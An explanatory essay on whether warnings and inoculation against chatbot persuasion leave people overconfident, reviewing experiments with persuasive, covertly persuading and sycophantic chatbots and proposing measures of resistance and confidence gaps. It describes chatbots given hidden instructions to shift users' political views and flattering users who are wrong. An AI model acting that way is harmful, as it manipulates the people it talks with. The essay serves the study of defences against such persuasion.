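# Can inoculation against AI persuasion backfire by producing false confidence?

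## What inoculation, AI persuasion and false confidence are

Psychological inoculation aims to make people harder to persuade. People receive a warning that someone will try to change their minds. They also see weakened examples of the arguments or tricks they will meet, with an explanation of what is wrong with each one. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961, and researchers have since applied it to politics, health and online misinformation. It now has a new use against chatbots that can change opinions in a few minutes of conversation. However, people who have had a warning or a lesson may feel better protected against these chatbots than they are.

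In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed a notice to Americans whose chatbot had instructions to shift their views. The notice explained that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may present only one side of an issue, and added, "They can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." It cut the shift by roughly half, so the chatbot still had some effect on people who had seen the warning. Someone who reads the notice, discusses housing policy with such a chatbot and then reports no effect may be right, or may have moved several points on a 100-point scale without noticing.

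People misjudge how much AI influences them even when nobody has warned them about it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had shifted their answers equally. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI system offered slanted suggestions for completing their sentences. Their opinions shifted towards the slant, and most noticed neither the slant nor its influence.

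### What an inoculation contains

A vaccine can contain a weakened virus, which prompts the body to build defences against the full-strength one. Inoculation theory applies the same idea to opinions. A weakened argument prompts people to prepare answers before they face a stronger one. Compton and van der Linden (2026), in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, put "threat" at the core of both medical and psychological inoculation. In psychology, the term means recognising that one's own position is open to influence. They suggest that a treatment needs enough threat to make people prepare, but that more threat does not necessarily add protection.

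Threat motivates people to defend a position, and the second part of an inoculation gives them the means to do so. The technical term for this part, used in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, is refutational preemption, which means answering the other side's arguments before the other side makes them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, offers a template that begins "warning: people may try to manipulate you by saying X" and continues "this is not true, because Y". For the housing conversation, an inoculation might warn the person that the chatbot will present many statistics that all favour one side, then show a few statistics of that kind and point out what they omit.

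An inoculation without the refutation is only a forewarning, a statement that a persuasion attempt is coming. Orchinik and Rand's notice is a forewarning. Inoculation and forewarning are easy to confuse because most inoculations open with a forewarning, which Compton and van der Linden describe as a common way of raising threat. But a forewarning alone puts people on guard without giving them counterarguments. It seems plausible that people's sense of protection would be most likely to differ from their actual protection when they receive only a forewarning, though that is a guess until someone measures both.

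An "AI-generated" label contains even less. It identifies the source but doesn't warn of an attempt to change anyone's opinion. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a banner of this kind that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". Another of their banners warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". That is a forewarning about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even when the user is wrong.

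Literacy teaching aims to build a general skill, not to prepare people for a particular attack. Media literacy is the ability to evaluate print and online messages, and AI literacy extends the idea to how chatbots work and where they go wrong. Compton and van der Linden distinguish inoculation from literacy teaching by the presence of threat. Literacy courses also tend to need time. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 28 media-literacy programmes on health, in which programmes of five hours or more were more likely to work than those of under an hour.

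Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Orchinik and Rand call their four-sentence notice an "AI literacy intervention". *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* points out that many writers also use "prebunking", a word for countering falsehoods before people meet them, for warnings and labels that lack the core elements of inoculation. A treatment's text is therefore a better guide to it than its name, because we can infer very little about a one-line banner from evidence that a game full of refutations protects people.

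### How persuasive AI now is

In this field, a "persuasive attack" is a message or conversation that tries to change a person's view after the treatment. The term doesn't imply malice. Attacks by chatbots can be more persuasive than those by skilled humans.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 typed conversations. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something neutral, without telling them whether their partner was human. In three of the four studies, the topics were British policy questions, and participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems moved views about 6 points more than world-championship debaters did, or about 4 points more when the debaters had practised against the AI that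 beat them. Professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved views by 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

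The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. An AI persuader made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and coached debaters could match it. The claims did not have to be true, and participants could hardly tell which were. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This is a problem for any notice that asks people to watch for inaccuracies, because someone who spots none has very weak grounds for concluding that the conversation was harmless.

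Among participants Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use, whereas the people in the studies above had all agreed to a conversation designed to persuade. The researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a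 month by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Part of the reason is that four in ten people in the covert persuasion group never met the subject at all. The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured opinion straight after it and ran no follow-up survey to see how much of the change lasted. Still, the result bears directly on warnings, because participants in the open conversation recognised the attempt to persuade them and, on average, changed their opinions anyway. They rated the chatbot as far more intent on persuading them than did participants who had chatted about autumn. Recognising the attempt may have weakened its effect.

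### How to read the experiments

Velez and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, in which chance decided who got which chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance. If people chose whether to read a warning, cautious people might choose to read it more often, and a researcher could mistake their caution for the warning's effect.

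Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a standardised effect size, usually *d*:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the untreated group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. TheTERM *g* expresses an effect in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples. The open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations, while the covert weeks moved it by 0.05 points, or 0.034 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 puts the average treated person above about 64 in every 100 untreated people. An effect of 0.034 puts that person above about 51, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

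A confidence interval shows how uncertain each of these estimates is. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval for the open conversation runs from 0.305 to 0.412, far from zero. The interval for the covert weeks runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be zero or double the estimate.

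Intervals matter most when a study reports that a treatment did not work. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss real personal disputes with a flattering chatbot, then asked how far they thought they were in the right. A banner about sycophancy changed their answers by a *d* of −0.08, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.03. That interval includes both zero and −0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth caring about, so the banner may have done nothing or a modest amount of good. Any finding of false confidence has the same problem, because it requires showing that people who felt safer were not harder to persuade. A small study can produce that pattern even when the protection is real, just by being too imprecise to detect it.

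Preregistration means filing the hypotheses, measures and planned analyses before seeing the results. In research on warnings, it guards against picking out a divergence after the fact and calling it a backfire, since a researcher who asks a dozen questions about trust, confidence and opinion will often find some pair of answers that diverge. Velez and colleagues preregistered their study before they collected any outcomes, and later listed six departures from the plan. Their figures of 1 and 21 percentage points depend on converting the answers into a yes-or-no vote, which the plan had not specified, so 0.034 and 0.36 are the firmer numbers.

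### Three things a treatment can change

A warning can change what people think of the AI, such as how objective or trustworthy it seems. It can also change their "perceived immunity", which is how hard they believe they are to persuade, and how far the conversation moves them. "Resistance" is how much less a persuasive attack moves a treated group than an untreated one. Researchers must compare groups to measure it because nobody can observe how far the same person would have moved without the warning. For the same reason, the person in the housing conversation cannot check the claim that the conversation had no effect.

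"False confidence" is a rise in perceived immunity without an equal rise in resistance. It is possible because trust in AI, perceived immunity and resistance can change independently. In experiments on AI, trust and resistance sometimes did not change together. Orchinik and Rand found that their notice halved persuasion but hardly changed general trust in generative AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot without clearly lowering its influence. They conclude that warnings "may offer a false sense of protection". That may be true, but the results they report cover only participants' opinions of the chatbot and of their own dispute. People can trust a chatbot less without feeling more resistant to it, and none of the results shows how resistant participants believed they were.

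The person who read the notice and reported no effect would not count as a case of false confidence either, since people underestimate an AI system's influence even without a notice. The notice causes false confidence only if warned people feel harder to persuade than unwarned people do, by more than their actual resistance justifies. The justified amount has to be defined carefully, because self-ratings and changes in opinion are measured in different units.

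## Deciding what would count as a backfire

Saying that a warning about chatbots "backfired" could mean at least four things. The warning might make people easier to persuade, lead them to overrate their protection, lead them to spend more time with persuasive chatbots because they feel safe, or make them doubt honest sources along with manipulative ones. Each failure requires different evidence, and an experiment that rules out one may provide no evidence about the others.

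Researchers often use the word "backfire" for several different outcomes. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,735 adults aged 45 and over, who watched either football highlights or a short video about a manipulation tactic, such as taking information out of context. In their summary of results, the researchers labelled three outcomes "Backfired": viewers more often saw manipulation tactics in honest content, felt less confident about detecting manipulation, or became more willing to share manipulative content. They labelled every significant rise in confidence "Improved".

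That scoring doesn't work for detecting false confidence. After the 50-second video on missing context, people were better at telling which content used the tactic (*d* = 0.35) and slightly less confident (*d* = −0.08), yet the drop in confidence was scored as a backfire.

### Four results that share a name

A boomerang occurs when the persuasive attack moves treated people further than untreated people. To show one, researchers need to randomly assign the treatment and record everyone's opinion before and after the attack.

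To detect false confidence, researchers also have to ask people, after the treatment and before the attack, how far they expect the attack to move them. Biddlestone and colleagues found a pattern that looks like false confidence. Participants who remembered seeing one of the videos in an earlier online campaign were the most confident about detecting manipulation, but people who had not seen the videos detected it best. However, participants had not been randomly assigned to see the campaign, and only 406 remembered it. Confident, inattentive people may simply be more likely to say they remember a video.

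In exposure compensation, people seek out or tolerate more persuasive contact because they feel protected. Researchers can observe it only if participants are free to start, avoid and leave conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a test of a notice disclosing that a chatbot's purpose was to persuade. The paper notes that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave early, and that the test's design could not capture this.

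Some evidence on people's intentions points away from compensation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants who received a strong warning about AI bias were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (*d* = −0.20). But the warning gave them a reason to avoid the AI rather than teaching them to resist its persuasion. A course that leaves people feeling skilled could make them more willing to use it.

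General distrust is a form of response bias, a tendency to call everything manipulative. A test that uses only manipulative material can't detect it, because a person who distrusts everything will get every item right. The test also needs honest content or, for chatbots, a conversation with one that presents both sides fairly. All six videos in the European study made people worse at recognising that honest content used none of the tactics (*d* from −0.09 to −0.24). But the same people's ratings of how manipulative that content was barely changed, so the evidence for distrust can depend on which question researchers ask.

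*From emergence to amplification*, a review of work on health misinformation, discusses this kind of suspicion under the heading "Backfire effect". The suspicion may come partly from study design, as van der Linden and colleagues note that scepticism can increase when participants see more false items than true ones. Signal detection measures can help to separate better judgement from a general leaning towards rating items as true or false.

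### Putting resistance and confidence on one scale

Resistance, *R*, is the share of the attack's effect that the treatment removes:

*R* = 1 − (shift in treated group ÷ shift in control group)

The shift is the average change of opinion in the direction the attacker wants, and the control group faces the attack without the treatment. An *R* of 1 means complete protection, 0 means none, and a negative value is a boomerang. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, untreated people moved by about 13 points and those who had read the disclosure moved by 6.3, so *R* was about 0.52.

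Orchinik and Rand used the same calculation, expressed as a percentage reduction, because the chatbot moved people much further on some topics than on others. Dividing by the control group's shift makes topics comparable, but it can make the result unreliable when that shift is small or uncertain. Their control groups moved by 8.42 points on average, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested would be an even worse basis for *R*, because the persuasion moved opinion by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If warned people had not moved, *R* would be 1, and if they had moved by 0.10 points, *R* would be −1, so a tenth of a point would separate perfect protection from a severe boomerang. It is safer to report the reduction in points alongside *R*.

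Confidence and resistance are measured in different units, and converting both to standard deviations does not make them comparable. The 20-second video on personal attacks raised confidence by 0.15 standard deviations and the ability to identify the tactic by 0.14. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that confidence rose by the right amount, because a standard deviation of confidence has no fixed equivalent in skill.

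One way round this is to ask people to predict their own shift. Before the housing conversation, for instance, they could say how many points they expect to move on the same 100-point scale that will record their opinion. The confidence gap, *G*, is then a subtraction:

*G* = actual shift − predicted shift

A positive *G* means that people moved further than they expected. Untreated people will probably have a positive gap too, so the sign of false confidence is a larger *G* in the treated group than in the control group. Rearranging the terms shows what that comparison measures:

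*G* in treated group − *G* in control group = fall in predicted shift − fall in actual shift

The fall in the predicted shift measures how much confidence people gained, and the fall in the actual shift measures how much protection they gained. The gap *G* can also rise without any gain in confidence. This happens in a boomerang, where treated people predict the same shift as the control group but then shift more than the control group does. A claim of false confidence therefore needs a fall in the predicted shift as well as a larger gap.

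### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Shifts are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Group | Actual shift | Predicted shift | Confidence gap *G* | Resistance *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8 | 3 | 5 | – |
| Treatment A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Treatment B | 7.7 | 1 | 6.7 | 0.04 |

People in both treatment groups expect to move by 1 point, while untreated people expect to move by 3. Measuring only confidence would therefore show no difference between the two treatments. Treatment A shrinks the gap between expected and actual movement from 5 points to 3, so the added confidence is justified. Treatment B widens that gap from 5 points to 6.7, so the added confidence is false, because people gain 2 points of confidence but only 0.3 points of protection.

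Treatment B did not boomerang. It even helped a little, and a trial that looked only for boomerangs would clear it.

The verdict on Treatment A depends on measuring the shifts in points. In percentage terms, the treatment cut the predicted shift by two-thirds but the actual shift by only half, which would look like false confidence. Points seem better because they measure how much influence people fail to anticipate, but researchers should specify which measure they will use in the preregistration.

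Exposure compensation adds a second calculation. Suppose treated people have more persuasive conversations than they otherwise would, by a fraction *e*, so that *e* = 0.5 means half as many again. If each conversation has the same effect, their total influence relative to untreated people is

(1 + *e*) × (1 − *R*)

The treatment does net harm when this product is above 1, which happens when *e* is greater than *R* ÷ (1 − *R*). For Treatment A the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so exposure would have to double to cancel the protection. For Treatment B the threshold is about 0.04, which is one extra conversation for someone who would otherwise have had 25. The disclosure notice has an *R* of 0.52, so exposure would have to slightly more than double to cancel its benefit.

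Conversations on one subject cannot keep having equal effects for long, because twenty-five of them at 8 points each would move a person 200 points on a 100-point scale. If later conversations add less than the first, exposure has to rise by more than the formula gives before it cancels the protection. The formula fits better when each conversation is about a new subject. Even then, the amount of contact can be a poor guide to influence, as the small effect of the eight covert weeks suggests.

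### The original backfire effect

The term "backfire effect" became well known through research on correcting false claims that people may believe. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave American undergraduates mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, which some versions then corrected. In the first experiment, with 130 students, the correction cited a report that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons when the United States invaded. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among everyone else, 13% of those who read the correction agreed, compared with 22% of those who did not.

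That comparison included only 33 conservatives. When the researchers repeated the experiment a few months later, with simpler wording and a new group of students, the correction made conservatives less likely to hold the false belief. A correction about tax cuts did backfire: 67% of conservatives who read it agreed with the false claim, compared with 36% of those who did not read it. Another correction addressed the belief, more common among liberals, that President Bush had banned stem cell research. It failed to persuade liberals but did not backfire.

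Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue against an unwelcome correction so vigorously that they end up with more reasons for their old view than they started with. Inoculation tries to provoke the same counterarguing, but in advance and against a manipulator.

Larger tests mostly failed to find the effect. In the largest, described in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people. They corrected claims on 52 issues that seemed likely to provoke a backfire, and none did. Nyhan, reviewing his own work in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), called such effects "extremely rare in practice" and said that media coverage had exaggerated a result from two of five studies. Porter and Wood (2024) concluded much the same in *Factual corrections*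 and added that the remaining cases may be artefacts of research design.

Poor measurement could produce apparent backfires. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found backfires in 37% of results that relied on a single question and in 8% of those that combined several. Answers to a single question contain a lot of random error, so someone who gives an unusually low rating the first time will tend to give a higher one the second time, even if nothing has changed. This is regression to the mean, and in a group chosen for its low ratings it can look as if the correction strengthened the false belief. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier vaccine experiment, using several questions per outcome and adding a measurement before the correction. The backfire found in the earlier experiment did not reappear.

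A separate dispute concerns how well corrections work. A 2023 analysis of 75 studies concluded that attempts to correct false beliefs about science had, on average, failed (*d* = 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this result came from averaging two distinct types of effect together. Pooling studies of "backfire" from warnings runs the same risk, because a fall in confidence and a rise in distrust should not be averaged together.

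### Why this says little about false confidence

This history is fairly good evidence against expecting boomerangs, provided that findings about corrections also apply to treatments given before an attack. But it doesn't show that warnings are safe, because it offers little evidence about false confidence. These experiments measured whether people believed a claim after seeing a correction. To detect false confidence, researchers would also have had to ask people how persuadable they felt and then expose them to a new attempt at persuasion.

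A treatment can also help people while giving them false confidence, as Treatment B does. If two treatments raise confidence equally, more of that confidence is unearned in the one that provides less protection. Treatments could therefore show many small benefits and almost no boomerangs, yet still produce a great deal of false confidence. Inoculations may be more likely to do this than corrections, because a correction settles one factual question while an inoculation can give people the impression that they have acquired a skill. This is a conjecture, but the rarity of the original backfire effect is not evidence against it.

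The lessons about measurement carry over. Like belief in a false claim, a predicted shift will be noisy if it is measured with a single question. Small groups picked out after the fact are also especially risky here, because *G* is calculated by subtracting the prediction. People selected because they expected to move least would therefore tend to have the largest confidence gaps, even if nobody had received a warning.

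## Choosing what the inoculation contains

Inoculation theory began as a remedy for overconfidence. In 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis studied "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear them disputed, such as that brushing one's teeth often is good. McGuire thought that people avoid arguments against their beliefs. He wrote in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961) that a person who has done so tends to remain "highly confident about his beliefs, but also to be highly vulnerable" when a strong objection comes.

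If that is right, giving people more reasons for a truism will do little to protect it, because they already think it is obvious and have no motive to study the reasons. They first need to learn that someone could attack the belief. A good inoculation would therefore lower people's confidence before raising their resistance, and a designer has to consider how each component affects both.

### Supporting arguments and refutations

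McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) compared supportive lessons, which gave students arguments for a truism, with refutational lessons, which gave them weakened arguments against it and explained what was wrong with each one. A few days later, the students read a strong attack on the truism, and those who had read refutations changed their minds least. The article reports too few statistics to calculate an exact effect size, but *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) conservatively estimates that refutational lessons beat supportive ones by roughly 0.7 standard deviations and no lesson by roughly 0.9.

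In McGuire's follow-up, 168 students at the University of Illinois read messages of about 600 words on four health truisms, then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. Some attacks used the arguments that the lesson had refuted, and others used new ones. The table shows average agreement when the lesson came before the attack.

| Lesson | No attack | Attack with refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
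|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutations only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Supporting arguments raised students' belief by 1.04 points, more than any other lesson did. The attack then lowered their belief by 2.94 points, compared with 2.50 for students who had read nothing, and they finished only slightly higher than those students. Anyone who judged the lessons by how sure students felt immediately afterwards would have chosen the supportive one.

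This is the closest the early research comes to showing false confidence, but McGuire used overconfidence to explain his results without measuring it. He asked students how true a belief was, not how easily someone might talk them out of it. A student could be nearly certain about yearly check-ups and still suspect that a clever doctor could change their mind.

The results for new arguments matter most for chatbots, because a persuasive chatbot can make many claims in one conversation and no designer can refute all of them in advance. Measured from the untreated level of 12.44, the resistance *R* from refutations alone was 0.89 against the arguments they covered and 0.01 against new ones. Adding supporting arguments raised *R* against new arguments to 0.52.

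McGuire suspected that the students had needed more time. In two earlier experiments, refutations had protected people against new arguments, but the attack came two days or a week after the lesson. In this experiment, it came immediately. He proposed that refutations alert people to a weakness, and that people then look for their own reasons to hold the belief. He thought this search takes a while because they have never had to defend the belief, whereas a supportive message supplies the reasons at once.

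Later research is more encouraging about new arguments. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) pooled decades of experiments and found that inoculation protected people against arguments it had not mentioned, according to *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*. McGuire's failure to find this may be an exception, but it is still worrying because a notice that appears as a chatbot opens also gives people no time to prepare.

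McGuire also warned against applying his results to controversial subjects. People who know that others dispute their view have a reason to study supporting arguments, so he expected those arguments alone to work better on such subjects. Housing policy is controversial, and few people think their view of it is beyond dispute. People may still overestimate their own ability to notice and resist a chatbot's influence, and refuting arguments about housing does not obviously correct that.

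### The 2023 replication

Fransen and colleagues repeated the 1961 experiment with students at three Dutch universities. They used one truism from the original, about the benefits of antibiotics, and a modern one, about the importance of investing in education. Students read essays that supported the beliefs, essays that inoculated them against attack, or nothing, and faced the attack two to seven days later. Among the 679 students in the analysis, belief fell by 1.40 points in those who were inoculated, 2.40 in those who read supporting essays and 2.22 in those who read nothing.

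Inoculation therefore had an *R* of 0.37, while supporting arguments had no protective effect. Inoculation outperformed no treatment by about 0.4 standard deviations, much the same as in the pooled analysis by Banas and Rains. It outperformed supporting arguments by about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 in the pooled analysis. Only about half of the pooled studies compared inoculation with supporting arguments, and the analysis left out McGuire's experiments because he had reported too few statistics.

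Fransen and colleagues followed the original procedure and first measured belief after the lesson, which makes the result harder to interpret. At that point, inoculated students scored 12.91, slightly below the untreated students' 13.13, perhaps because they had just read arguments against the belief. After the attack, inoculated students scored 11.51 and untreated students 10.91. The benefit of inoculation was thus 0.60 points, although inoculated students' scores fell by 0.82 points less.

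The starting points also affect the comparison between topics. On antibiotics, inoculated students' scores did not fall significantly less than untreated students' scores (1.06 points against 1.40), while on education they clearly did (1.74 against 3.04). Yet the inoculated students finished above the untreated students by similar amounts, 0.51 points on antibiotics and 0.69 on education. Students given supporting arguments on antibiotics started almost a point higher than the untreated group and finished at about the same level. Their scores fell by 2.22 points, which gives an *R* of −0.59, but this apparent boomerang comes from measuring the baseline too late.

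Another problem was that the researchers excluded 188 students whose belief was below 10 after the lesson. If the inoculation's counterarguments had seriously weakened some students' beliefs, those students would have been the most likely to be excluded. Fransen and colleagues recommend measuring belief before the treatment, after it and after the attack. Researchers testing a chatbot warning should do the same, and should decide whom to exclude before anyone reads the warning.

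Another study suggests that supporting arguments can do harm. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, gave students in Hong Kong an inoculation about COVID-19 vaccines, a conventional pro-vaccination message, or no message. A week later, all the students read an article full of vaccine conspiracy theories. Their attitudes to the vaccine then averaged 4.58 on a seven-point scale after inoculation, 4.06 after the supportive message and 4.85 after no message. The inoculated students did not differ detectably from those given no message, but those given the supportive message were clearly more negative.

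Jiang and colleagues suggest that students who distrusted the government disliked a message that sounded official. This is plausible, but the final sample had only 123 students, and more than a third of the original participants had dropped out. The result is a reason to test different messengers, but it is too weak to show that supportive messages generally make people easier to persuade.

### Threat as a deliberate loss of confidence

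Threat is the ingredient that targets confidence most directly, because it is meant to lower perceived immunity. For example, students in Hong Kong were told that they would meet arguments against the vaccine, "some of which are so persuasive that they may cause you to question" their attitude. The refutations that follow probably raise perceived immunity again by showing people that the arguments have answers. Confidence could therefore fall and recover within a few minutes, so measuring it between the threat and the refutations may give a different result from measuring it at the end.

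If threat makes people defend themselves, those who feel more threatened should resist persuasion better. Banas and Rains did not find that pattern in their pooled analysis. Jiang and colleagues think the analysis may have included too few studies to detect it. In their own experiment, inoculation's advantage over the supportive message was largest among the students who felt most threatened, but only for attitudes, not for intention to get vaccinated. The researchers did not randomly assign how threatened students felt, so the most threatened students may have differed from the rest in other ways.

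*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in China that tested the role of threat, with a final sample of 167 people. For five days, players judged whether news items were true and learned which tactics the false ones used. They became better at recognising misinformation. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate change, and found no evidence that the effect passed through threat.

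The trial is weak evidence against threat, however, because its questions did not measure what the theory means by the term, which is feeling easy to mislead. Participants rated how they felt about news of future pandemics, using pairs of words such as "calm" and "anxious" or "scary" and "non-scary". A person can be frightened by such news without feeling easy to mislead, and the reverse is also possible. The Hong Kong study used the same adjectives. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such words suit physical danger better than a challenge to one's opinions. Before people talk to a chatbot, it would be more useful to ask them how likely they think it is that the chatbot could change their mind.

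The game did seem to work through "persuasion knowledge", meaning what people know about the tactics used to influence them. But the researchers measured this knowledge by asking people to rate their own understanding, with statements such as "I understand that Internet rumormongers can use specific strategies to attract attention". This is closer to measuring confidence than testing knowledge. The reported numbers also contain an error, since the estimate of 0.025 falls outside its own confidence interval (0.034 to 0.075). It would be unwise to design a warning around this result.

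### Forewarning without refutation

A forewarning consists of little more than the threat. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments that warned people a persuasive message was coming. After the message arrived, those who had been warned generally resisted it better than those who had not. This fits the results for two notices about persuasive chatbots, one tested by Orchinik and Rand and the other in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Each notice removed about half of the persuasive effect.

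Wood and Quinn also found that warnings could shift people towards the message before it arrived. They attributed this to people's wish to protect their self-image. Someone who expects a persuasive speech can avoid looking gullible by shifting their view slightly towards the message in advance, so that any later agreement seems to be their own idea.

A shift of this kind can make a warning look better than it is. Suppose untreated people move 8 points during a conversation, while people who have read a warning move 3 points before the conversation starts and another 3 during it. Researchers who first measure opinions after the warning will record a shift of 3 points and an *R* of 0.63, but if they first measure opinions before the warning, they will record 6 points and an *R* of 0.25.

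An early shift could also mislead the people themselves. Someone who has already moved towards the chatbot's position may honestly report that the conversation changed their opinion very little. Researchers could test for this by asking people, after the warning but before any conversation, what their opinion is and how far they expect it to move.

### Telling people they can be fooled, and showing them

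People can accept that persuasion works but think it works mainly on others. Sagarin and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, tried to overcome this belief in three experiments on advertising. They taught students to distinguish legitimate appeals to authority, in which experts speak about their own field, from illegitimate ones, in which the supposed expert lacks relevant expertise. The lesson made illegitimate advertisements less persuasive and legitimate ones more so. In a second experiment, the effect extended to new advertisements and appeared outside the laboratory.

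The third experiment compared two ways of making the lesson personal. The researchers told some people that they were vulnerable to deceptive advertising. They asked others to rate a deceptive advertisement and then revealed the trick, so anyone who had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing learned that it had fooled them.

Showing people that they had been fooled made them significantly more resistant to illegitimate advertisements, but telling them that they were vulnerable did not. Legitimate advertisements also became more persuasive, so the lesson did more than make people suspicious of everything.

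These results are the best argument for including a demonstration, but participants only rated how persuasive the advertisements were. Nobody measured whether the advertisements changed what they believed or bought. People who have just learned that a trick fooled them may be reluctant to call the next advertisement persuasive, even if it persuades them. The ratings could have fallen because people resisted better, because they felt harder to persuade, or both.

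Rosenthal (2012), in *Overcoming Cognitive and Motivational Barriers to Media Literacy*, used a similar demonstration with 882 people online and also measured how vulnerable they felt. Participants first rated a printed advertisement. Those in the demonstration group then saw their own rating again, with an explanation of how the advertisement appealed to freshness and scarcity. They read that if they had found it at least somewhat convincing, "you let the advertiser manipulate you with some very common ...". Everyone then watched a video advertisement for food that used neither tactic.

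The demonstration lowered the video's rated persuasiveness from 4.74 to 4.15 and raised distrust of it from 2.39 to 3.19, but it did not make people feel more vulnerable. Participants also rated how much the video affected them and how much it would affect others. The control group rated the effect on others 0.35 points higher than the effect on themselves, and the demonstration group rated it 0.73 points higher. The treatment was meant to weaken people's belief that they were less susceptible than others, but it about doubled that gap, at least for this advertisement. People's ratings of how persuadable they were in general hardly changed.

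About a third of the fall in rated persuasiveness was statistically linked to more critical thoughts about the advertisement. Rosenthal concluded that the demonstration had worked as a very short media-literacy lesson by encouraging people to argue back. She also thought the demonstration's language might have been too strong for such a harmless advertisement. Some participants wrote that they were more suspicious of the researcher than of the advertiser.

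Rosenthal's results could reflect false confidence, but they don't establish it. If the demonstration helped people resist the video, they were right to think it affected them less than it would affect others who had not had the lesson. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure the video's actual influence, for example by recording what people chose to buy.

Another of her results suggests that distrust may not protect people from persuasion. Participants distrusted emotional advertisements more than informational ones (2.94 against 2.63), yet rated them as more persuasive (4.59 against 4.32). People who notice their own distrust may conclude that a message can no longer affect them. A chatbot warning that lowers trust could encourage the same mistake.

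A demonstration could have people discuss a minor issue with a persuasive chatbot and then show them their opinion ratings from before and after. Seeing their own opinion change might convince them more than learning that an advertisement they had rated "somewhat convincing" used a trick. But a single person's ratings also drift for other reasons, and some people would by chance show no change and feel reassured. It would be more accurate to tell everyone how far opinions moved on average in that conversation, and that an unchanged rating doesn't prove immunity. People may still not believe that they are vulnerable, since telling people so achieved little in Sagarin and colleagues' experiment.

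### Reading, writing, games and chatbots

McGuire and Papageorgis had some students read their lesson and others write part of it themselves, and found similar results for both. Banas and Rains later found that inoculation worked whether people read refutations or produced their own. The format may matter more for people's confidence than for their resistance to persuasion. Writing a good answer to an argument gives someone direct evidence that they can answer it, but not that they can answer other arguments or an opponent who replies.

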